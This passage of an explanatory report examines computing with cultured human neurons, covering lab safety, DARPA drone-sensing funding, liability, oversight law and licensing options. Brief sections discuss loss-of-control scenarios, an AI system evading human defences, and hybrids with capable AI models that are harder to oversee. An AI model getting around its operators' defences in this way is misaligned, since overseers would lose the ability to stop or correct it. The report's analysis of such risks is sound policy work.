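For now, contamination is a greater threat to the cultures than to people. The warm, nutritious fluid that sustains neurons also suits bacteria and fungi, which can enter whenever someone changes the fluid by hand. Zhou and colleagues added penicillin and streptomycin, which kill many bacteria but have no effect on viruses or fungi, and can hide a low-level infection. One bad batch of fluid could also ruin many units at once, so 20 cultures in a rack are not independent backups.

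The risk to staff comes mainly from handling human cells, which may carry a donor's viruses, and from some methods of making neurons. For part of the Pong study, Kagan and colleagues used a lentivirus to insert a gene that turns stem cells into neurons. Laboratories disable such viruses so they cannot reproduce, but if a worker is accidentally pricked with a contaminated needle, the virus could still insert the gene into the worker's cells. In their 2023 review, Kagan and colleagues describe alternative cell lines that already contain the gene, which can be switched on with a chemical.

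Biological computers may move from laboratories into data centres, where most technicians are not trained to handle human tissue or its waste. This is a more practical problem than escape, which is unrealistic because the finished neurons cannot survive outside their life support.

### Military and intelligence funding

Taipei Times (2023) reported in July that Australia's Department of Defence and Office of National Intelligence had funded a team led by Monash University and Cortical Labs to do this research. The grant was almost 600,000 Australian dollars, according to Monash University's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures prestigious grant funding*, although the newspaper gave the amount in US dollars.

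Adeel Razi, who led the project, said the aim was to understand how brains keep learning new skills without losing old ones, and to build AI that can do the same. He said machines such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and autonomous drones would need this ability, and that the results could give Australia "a significant strategic advantage". The grant shows that security agencies are interested in the technology, but not that anyone was building a weapon.

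DARPA's *Organoid Cytomorphic Intelligence Resulting from Convergent Understanding and Information Transfer (O-Circuit)* (2026), published in May, offers $36 million for the first two phases, shared among about five to seven projects. Some teams will try to give neural tissue better learning and memory. Others will connect it to biological smell sensors and use it to guide drones towards chemicals such as explosives precursors or harmless stand-ins for chemical weapons. DARPA says on its *O-Circuit* page that it wants computers that use little power because troops in the field have limited electricity and are hard to resupply.

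| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man | Over 2,200 | Over 16,000 |
| Time the tissue must retain its skill | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Energy used by the tissue per day | 10 milliwatt-hours | 10 milliwatt-hours |
| Chemicals detected at one part per million | 50 | 100 |
| Detection accuracy | Over 70% | Over 90% |
| Time to find a source up to 50 metres away | 15 minutes, one chemical | 5 minutes, two chemicals |

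Random play scores about 310 in the game, and people average about 16,000 after two hours of practice. DARPA acknowledges that existing cultures manage only simple tasks and do not retain their performance, so these targets far exceed published results.

DARPA's energy target covers only the nutrients the tissue consumes. A whole CL1, including its electronics and life support, uses more than 50,000 times that target. Teams must report how much energy their support equipment uses, but DARPA sets no limit on it. A team could therefore meet the target with a system that needs too much power to be useful to soldiers who are short of it.

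Finding explosives or poison gas could save lives, and DARPA says that O-Circuit is unclassified and has no concrete plans to transfer the technology to troops. But a system that can steer a drone to a chemical source could also help steer an armed drone to a target. A more immediate danger is that people will trust an unreliable detector. A system that barely met the Phase 1 target could be wrong almost three times in ten, which is too often to rely on when deciding whether to remove a gas mask.

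DARPA requires each team to identify the ethical concerns its approach raises and update that assessment during the programme. This is a useful start, but a team that wants its funding renewed has little reason to stress the most troubling possibilities.

### Who is responsible when a hybrid causes harm

If a warehouse robot guided by a neuron culture and an AI model hit a worker, the cause could be that the cells had drifted, the model had misread their spikes, or a remote user had changed the pulses sent to the cells. Barros and colleagues warn that when the cells and the software both adapt, it becomes hard to explain improvements or assign responsibility. They want it to be clear, for each system, which part performs which computation and how that division changes.

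Good records of this kind would help investigators find the cause, but knowing the cause would not establish who is responsible. A culture cannot compensate anyone or take precautions, so people and organisations must be held responsible. The strongest claim is usually against whoever put the system in control of something dangerous, since they could have tested it, limited its commands or used ordinary software. A supplier that concealed known drift would share the blame. Uncertainty about what the cells contributed should not excuse either of them.

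The companies involved could reduce that uncertainty before an accident. One question put to DARPA about O-Circuit was whether its tests would keep the decoder fixed while replacing the neurons with a non-living material. That comparison would help show whether an improvement came from the tissue or the software. DARPA requires teams to provide data showing that the tissue generates the system's outputs, but it did not commit to the comparison.

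### Whether biological intelligence could arrive first

Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its operators do not want and they can no longer stop or correct it. Such a system would have to plan, act in the world and get around human defences. Nobody has shown that a neural culture can do any of these things beyond steering through a very simple game. An operator can also stop a culture by disconnecting it.

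In the Pong paper, Kagan and colleagues nevertheless wrote that general biological intelligence might, in theory, arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They cited the efficiency of biological systems and their evolutionary advantage. In Monash's announcement of the 2023 grant, Kagan called living neurons "the only material known to produce generalised intelligence".

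Conclusions about brains don't automatically apply to cultured neurons, because a culture lacks the architecture that evolution gave the brain. Efficiency alone also doesn't determine how soon a technology will advance, since one that wastes energy can still improve faster than an efficient one, especially if engineers can copy every success.

The record since 2022 also counts heavily against the prediction. The Dresden culture was right about half the time when it had four handwritten digits to tell apart. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that publicly available AI models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. Most of METR's tasks involve software. The two results measure different things,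 and the digit result comes from one culture with one method. Even so, the gap is so wide that general intelligence now looks very unlikely to arrive first in a dish.

### What would have to change

Adding more neurons would not be enough. DARPA noted in an earlier notice that a fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, fewer than many CL1 cultures, yet a fly can find food, avoid danger and control its flight. DARPA suspects that the cultures' simple structure limits what they can do. Building something more like a brain would mean growing several specialised regions and connecting them usefully. Larger tissue would also need a better supply of nutrients and oxygen, because cells deep inside it starve.

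The tissue would have to live longer and, above all, remember what it learned, because a system that has to relearn a simple game each morning cannot carry out a long plan. Barros and colleagues note that some platforms have kept organoids working for more than 100 days, while demonstrations of learning have used sessions as short as 20 minutes. They propose 24 hours of continuous work at a task as a near-term goal.

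Information would also have to move in and out much faster. In the navigation study, each sensor reading had three possible values, so it carried at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. With one reading every 6 to 12 seconds, the culture received between 0.13 and 0.26 bits per second. At a common estimate of roughly one bit per letter, a page of 3,000 letters would take about three to six hours to send. The electrodes can carry more information than this simple task required, but experimenters would still have to find codes that the cells could use.

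Training may be the hardest problem, because experimenters cannot adjust a culture's connections directly. Nobody has a method for teaching cultured neurons language or long-term planning. Progress would probably be visible well before it became dangerous. Meeting DARPA's Phase 2 target would be a major advance for neural tissue, but ordinary software passed the human score in Ms. Pac-Man years ago.

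### Adding a capable AI model

A hybrid could become dangerous much sooner than a culture on its own, because its AI model might already be dangerous. If a model that can plan and write software uses a culture to choose between three moves, almost all the risk comes from the model. Barros and colleagues say it is an open question whether cells and AI together can do anything that neither could do alone. Comparing live, recorded and random spikes would help answer that question, as well as clarify the Doom result.

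The culture could still make such a system harder to oversee. Engineers would have one more part they could not inspect or restore, and a change in the cells might alter the model's behaviour if the model kept learning from their spikes. If the system already needed careful monitoring, that would be a good reason to leave the cells out unless they brought a clear benefit.

AI could also speed up work on the neurons. At Santa Cruz, a fairly simple program found training pulses that worked much better than random ones. A more capable model might design better experiments, find useful codes for communicating with the cells, and run thousands of trials through a cloud service. The cells would still need time to grow and respond, so progress would probably remain slower than in software.

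Cultures may be more likely to affect AI risk through the ideas researchers take from them. Razi's team wanted to use what it learned from neurons to build better AI. Takahashi (2026) reports in *The Biological Computing Co. teams up with AWS* that another company hopes to improve AI in data centres through brain-cell research. If researchers discovered how neurons learn from so few examples and turned this into an algorithm, anyone with the code could copy it, and the tissue's short life and limited connections would no longer constrain it.

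### Whether talk of danger does harm

There is a good case for saying less about the risk of cultured neurons escaping human control. The company's cultures struggle with four digits, and warning that they could take over the world gives it useful publicity by implying that its product is extremely powerful. Alarming stories can also draw attention away from contaminated cultures, unreported failures and donors who never agreed to have their cells used in a computer. Kagan and colleagues make a related argument in their 2023 review, which opposes precautions that give too little weight to the technology's benefits.

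But the same review says there are "compelling reasons" to expect biological intelligence to become a cornerstone of autonomous systems. Scientists who make that forecast can't reasonably dismiss questions about what happens if it comes true. The objection is also a stronger argument against dramatic predictions than against modest preparation. For example, operators could report when a culture keeps a skill for several days, learns a much harder task or measurably improves a capable AI model. These reports would take little effort and would also help with the more immediate problems of drift and unreliable results.

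## Laws, guidelines and oversight

Operators would have to volunteer such reports, because lawmakers wrote the existing rules with cell donors, laboratory animals and ordinary software in mind. Ishida and colleagues point out that brain organoids do not fit neatly into any of the law's separate categories of human subjects, animal subjects, human tissue and inanimate research materials. If a court treated an organoid as a human subject, human rights protections and strict limits on research would apply, whereas the rules for human tissue would mostly concern how the cells were obtained.

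### Professional guidelines and the 2021 US report

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, publishes guidelines that sort experiments by how much review they need. Some need only a report to an oversight committee, others need specialised review, and a few are prohibited. Researchers who grow organoids in a dish only have to report the work, however complex the tissue, according to the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026). The society has substantially revised the guidelines only three times in 18 years. The latest update changed only the rules on embryo models made from stem cells (ISSCR, 2025), so the 2021 approach to brain tissue still stands.

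The guidelines have no legal force of their own. University committees use them to review projects, some funders require researchers to follow them, and journals check that papers comply. This gives the society some influence over Cortical Labs' published experiments, but much less over a customer who rents a culture with their own money and never writes a paper.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report on human brain models in April 2021. According to Heidt's *New Report Dissects Ethics of Emerging Human Brain Cell Models*, it covers neural organoids, cell transplants and chimeras, which are animals that carry human cells. The committee thought it extremely unlikely that organoids would become conscious or feel pain in the foreseeable future. The report's advice is not binding. It appeared eight months before the Pong preprint, so the committee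 could not have considered a company that rents out neurons. The Academies write such reports only when someone pays for them, and they may never write another on this subject.

### The Asia Pacific recommendations

The Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group met in Singapore in November 2024 and published its recommendations in April 2026. Ishida and colleagues give them under eight headings:

- **Evidence:** base ethical debate and regulation on what organoids have been shown to do.
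- **Anticipation:** plan for the possibility of sentience, including what a sentient organoid's welfare might require.
- **Context:** compare organoids with animals, chimeras, human brains, ordinary neural cultures and AI, so that regulation is consistent.
- **Consent:** set clear standards that balance broad and specific consent.
- **Consciousness:** don't conclude that organoids are conscious, but don't rule it out for the future.
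- **Regulation:** start from good practice in animal research, and bring national and international standards closer together.
- **Hype:** explain the limitations of the science clearly.
- **Collaboration:** involve people from different disciplines and cultures, and agree on a shared vocabulary.

These principles are sensible, but they leave the hardest legal questions open. The group did not decide whether organoids need their own statute or only voluntary guidelines, how the law should define them, or what legal status they should have. It left detailed discussion of regulation for later. The group addressed its recommendations to researchers, institutions, funders, policymakers, ethics committees and journals, "among others", which presumably includes companies that sell neural computing.

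The group also chose to say little about joining organoids to computers, because it wanted to settle basic principles before advanced applications. That order made sense in November 2024, before the CL1 went on sale. By the time the paper came out, customers had been able to buy one for about a year.

Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs is one of the paper's 30 authors, and its warning against "premature and unnecessary regulation" suits his company. But his co-authors include Koplin and Savulescu, who have proposed detailed limits on research with organoids that might be conscious, so the paper is not simply the company's view.

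### Newer statements from Asilomar, China and Britain

In November 2025, 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar in California and discussed what an international system for overseeing neural organoids should do (Montojo, 2026, *From Principles to Practice*). The place was symbolic because scientists had met there in 1975 to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA safely.

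One working group noted that there is no central record of organoid research, so nobody knows how much is under way. The participants agreed that the field needs continuous monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance that anticipates problems. Most groups preferred a "light touch" to binding rules. The 2025 Asilomar Conference report acknowledges that guidance without enforcement depends on voluntary compliance, and suggests that journals and funders could require compliance. The ISSCR can already use journals and funders in this way, but this works poorly on a company with paying customers.

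The conference report proposes a two- to three-year process to draft guidelines on animal welfare, donor consent, misuse, communication and medical use. It leaves most of the debate about sentience to a parallel academic discussion to avoid delaying the guidelines. This is a practical choice, since ethicists could argue about sentience for decades, but the first version may include little about how to treat the tissue itself.

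The participants asked whether biocomputing needs separate consent and what moral status a combination of organoid and AI might have, but described these questions as largely theoretical. The consent question is already practical, because companies are renting out human neurons.

China has gone further, at least in its written guidelines. *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids model* (2026) describes the country's 2025 guidelines as the first unified national ones in the world. They require researchers to check for consciousness with several kinds of measurement. They also limit the proportion of human cells in chimeras and ban implanting embryo models. Several measurements are better than one, but they would give false confidence if they all responded to the same feature of the network, as measures of complexity and criticality may do.

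In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, concluded in *Neural organoids* (May 2026) that new legislation would be premature and disproportionate, because current organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. The council wants this position kept under review. In the first of its nine recommendations, it asks the government to explore how it could regulate new biotechnologies in future.

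The Nuffield Council on Bioethics then set up a group to write practical guidance. The group's members include the Human Tissue Authority and the regulators of animal research, according to the council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026). The guidance will consider organoids combined with "computational technologies", which makes it more relevant to machines like the CL1 than most earlier documents. But it will be guidance for research, so it may not cover a person who rents neurons to play a game.

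### Human tissue law

Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 shows why tissue law can fail to cover neural computers. Parliament passed it after hospitals had kept organs from dead patients without proper consent. The Act does not cover material made from human cells outside the body, so it does not apply to making or using neural organoids. Parliament could not have planned for iPSCs, which were first made two years later. The research regulator HRA (2026) says that organoid work comes within its remit if it involves people or their tissue, which leaves a gap for experiments on existing cell lines.

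Cortical Labs' main site is in the Australian state of Victoria, where the Human Tissue Act 1982 governs the donation of tissue and restricts its sale. The Act defines tissue as including substances extracted from the human body. A blood sample clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a neuron grown years later from a reprogrammed blood cell does. Even if it does, the Act is about how people donate and trade tissue, not about what may be done to it in a computer.

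Australian research ethics committees follow the National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research, which is meant to protect people who take part in research or provide samples. Universities and other institutions must comply with it to receive public research money, so it would have covered Monash University's part in the government-funded project with Cortical Labs. A private company using its own money has no general legal duty to submit every project to a committee.

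Singapore's Human Biomedical Research Act 2015 has more force, because it is a statute and applies to companies as well as universities. But it mainly covers research into disease, injury and human performance that involves people or identifiable samples and data. A drug study on the Singapore rack might therefore need approval if the cells could be traced to a donor, but running a game on the same cells probably would not. The National University of Singapore can require its own review of any work in its laboratory, but that requirement might not apply once the technology moves into DayOne's commercial data centres.

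Both countries restrict trade in human tissue, but a cloud customer pays for access to a machine and receives recordings, not cells. Buying a CL1 with a living culture is closer to buying tissue, and a court would have to decide whether the restrictions cover processed neurons.

### Animal welfare law

Animal welfare statutes usually protect animals by type. Victoria's Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act 1986 covers live vertebrates and some invertebrates, and excludes humans. It does not apply to human or mouse neurons on a chip, because they are not animals. An ethics committee has to approve killing a pregnant mouse to get mouse neurons, but its concern is the mouse rather than the neurons.

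Human neurons are subject to stricter rules in an animal's brain than on a chip. Singapore's Act places special restrictions on putting human neural cells into the brain of a living animal, and American universities would send such a project to their animal care committees. Neither safeguard applies if the same cells are put on a chip and given random pulses for months. The difference is defensible today, because the animal is certainly sentient and the chip culture probably is not. It would be hard to defend if a culture became a serious candidate for sentience.

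Legislators have extended animal protection to other kinds of animals, such as octopuses, by adding them to a list. This would not work well for neuron cultures, because two cultures made from the same human cell line can differ greatly in structure. A law would have to describe the features that matter instead of naming a species.

### Whether a CL1 is an AI system in Europe

The EU AI Act applies to "machine-based" systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include in that term "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". A CL1 is therefore machine-based if its cells compute anything, and it would probably qualify anyway because of its chip and software.

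To meet the definition, a system must be machine-based, work with some independence from people, and infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The ability to keep learning after release is optional. Systems that only follow rules written by people do not count.

Whether a system meets the requirement to infer depends on the experiment. In the Dresden digit study, the Braille study and Doom, researchers trained software to interpret the spikes. Such software learns from data, so these systems would probably meet the requirement even if the cells contributed nothing. In Pong and the navigation task, any learning had to happen in the cells. The European Commission includes reinforcement learning among the techniques that meet the requirement. Cultures fit that category quite well if they learn from the consequences of their moves, but the case is much weaker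 if stimulation merely changes how they fire. A lawyer might need a yoked control to help distinguish these possibilities, but the experimenters left it out.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even a clear answer would do little to protect the cells, because the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Its strictest duties depend on a system's purpose. A neural computer that helped to diagnose patients could face heavy obligations, while one that played a game would face very few. The Act also exempts systems that developers make and use solely for scientific research.

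### A private user and a rented culture

Suppose a woman in Germany rents a culture of neurons in Melbourne for $300 a week. She works from home, has no connection with a university, and wants to train the neurons to play a simple game. She sends code to Australia and receives recordings of the neurons' spikes, but no cells cross a border.

| Rule | Must someone review her project? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
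| ISSCR guidelines | No | She has no university, funder or journal to enforce them |
| Australian National Statement | Probably not | She is not studying people, and belongs to no institution that has agreed to follow it |
| Victoria's Human Tissue Act | No | It covers donation and trade, and she receives only data |
| Victoria's animal cruelty law | No | The culture is not an animal |
| EU AI Act | No | It exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes |

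Cortical Labs might have some duties under the AI Act if it offers an AI system to customers in Europe, but a hobbyist's game would not normally trigger an outside review. Neither would sending the neurons random pulses all day to see what happened. To do something similar to a mouse, the hobbyist would need a licensed laboratory and official permission.

She would face more oversight if her case were slightly different. If she worked at a university, its ethics committee might want to review the project. If she submitted a paper, the journal could ask about the cells and the approval. If she sold a medical test based on the culture, medical device regulators would take an interest. Private customers with no plans to publish are the least supervised, and a cloud service makes such customers possible.

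For now, this gap probably doesn't harm the culture, since there is little reason to think the culture can feel anything. But it matters to the donor, whose consent may not cover using their cells to play games. The gap would remain if Cortical Labs replaced the flat cultures with more complex tissue, because none of the answers in the table depends on what the tissue can do.

### What Cortical Labs has committed to

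The company is therefore the only organisation certain to be able to stop her, because its staff maintain the cells and it controls access to the machines.

Cortical Labs' scientists have written that donors consented and that the field should consult the public and anticipate problems. Through Kagan, the company has also endorsed the Asia Pacific recommendations, which suggest measuring traits linked to moral status as tissue becomes more complex. Kagan has worked with ethicists for years, which many technology companies have not done. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* notes that the Pong paper stressed the importance of following ethical guidelines but did not discuss the ethical implications in detail.

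Donors and regulators cannot enforce recommendations made in a journal. The recommendations are also hard to reconcile with the company's marketing. Cortical Labs says on its home page that it has made neurons on chips "available to anyone", and it offers its cloud to people who have no specialised laboratory. Wider access helps independent research, but it also takes projects outside the institutions that would normally review them.

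Journals review Cortical Labs' papers, universities review their joint projects with the company, and public funders can attach conditions to grants, but none of them has a duty to look at an ordinary rental. The company could partly fill this gap by publishing what customers may do with a culture, how it screens projects and how many it has refused. An independent panel could then check a sample of rentals against those rules. This would be fairly easy because all the stimulation passes through the company's own system.

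### Ethicists inside projects

Anticipatory governance means trying to deal with problems while people are still designing a technology. The Baltimore Declaration, a 2023 call to develop computing with organoids, asked for ethics to be part of the work at every step. Gaillard makes a similar proposal, based on engineering ethics, that designers ask whether a different design would avoid a bad result. For a neural computer, an ethicist might ask early on why a new culture needs a certain type of cell, when leaving it out is still easy.

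Speculation can distract from more immediate problems. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) argue that ethical debate about combining AI with neural organoids should focus on issues with better evidence, such as what happens when AI models analyse organoid data or control the stimulation. Some of the literature deserves this criticism, but there is still good reason to have an ethicist in the laboratory, because someone who sees the real experiments is well placed to notice a faulty analysis or a misleading consent form.

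Independence is a bigger problem, since an ethicist paid by the company may hesitate to oppose a profitable product. A university could employ the ethicist instead, and the company could agree to publish the advice. Even then, the ethicist would need some power to delay a project to protect anything.

### Review when tissue reaches a threshold

Participants at Asilomar suggested defining combinations of size, complexity and function that would make ethical review compulsory. This would spare researchers the paperwork for simple cultures and focus review where it is most likely to matter.

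Nobody has validated a marker of feeling in cultured neurons. A threshold based on an unvalidated marker could stop harmless work and miss neurons that do feel. It would also give companies a reason not to take the measurement, because a company that never took it would never reach the threshold.

Regulators could avoid much of this problem by triggering a review based on design facts that a supplier already knows, such as whether the tissue includes a pain pathway or something that works like a brainstem, and whether it developed in a closed loop. They could add measurements as the science improves. A trigger only has to get someone to look at the project, so it does not require proof that the tissue feels anything.

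### Licensing

Under a licensing scheme, a company would need permission to run a neural computing service and could lose it for breaking the conditions. Birch's proposal, which ties a licence to a code of good practice, would suit cloud services well because a few companies keep the cultures in a few buildings, though thousands of customers may use them. Customers such as the woman in Germany would not need their own licences.

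The Nuffield Council's view that legislation is premature counts against licensing commercial computing with human neurons. However, the council was mainly considering research, where a new law would affect many laboratories. A licence limited to commercial computing would affect very few businesses and leave medical research alone. It could start with modest conditions, such as valid donor consent, limits on stimulation, and a duty to report new types of tissue.

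Ishida and colleagues warn that differences between national laws encourage companies to move to countries with looser rules. Remote access makes moving easier, since customers would hardly notice. A country could respond by requiring a licence to sell the service to its residents, wherever the machines are. Some companies would evade this requirement, but a company that hopes to sell to hospitals and universities has good reason to comply.

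### Limits on size

A cap on neuron numbers would be easy to check, but the number of neurons is a poor guide to whether a system can feel, and engineers could get round the cap by linking units. At published counts of 200,000 or 800,000 neurons, a single CL1 would fall below a limit of one million, but HIVE's 15 units would together hold 3 million or 12 million. Regulators would have to decide whether HIVE is one system or 15, and theories of consciousness give different answers.

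A limit on the number of neurons works better as a trigger for review than as a ban. An operator who wanted to exceed it would have to explain how the neurons are connected and why the job needs so many. This would inconvenience some harmless projects, but a short form is a small burden, and without it nobody outside the company would know what it is building.

### A moratorium

Metzinger's proposed moratorium is the only one of these remedies that would rule out creating suffering by accident, provided everyone obeyed it. A ban on all neural cultures would be out of proportion to the evidence about present cultures, and it would also stop medical research. Ishida and colleagues point out that it could lead to more suffering if scientists used animals instead.

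Countries could avoid most of these drawbacks with a narrower pause, banning commercial computing with tissue that contains a working brainstem or a pain pathway until an independent body has assessed the tissue. No published CL1 experiment has used such tissue, so the ban would not interrupt Cortical Labs' current business. Medical researchers could still apply to use the tissue.

The pause on recombinant DNA research is a useful precedent. In 1974, molecular biologists voluntarily paused some experiments, and after the 1975 Asilomar conference they resumed work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. They could agree on tests for whether a microbe would survive outside the laboratory, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether neural tissue can feel, so a pause on riskier tissue could last much longer. That delay would be a real drawback, but a small one for computing,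 because customers can use ordinary chips in the meantime.
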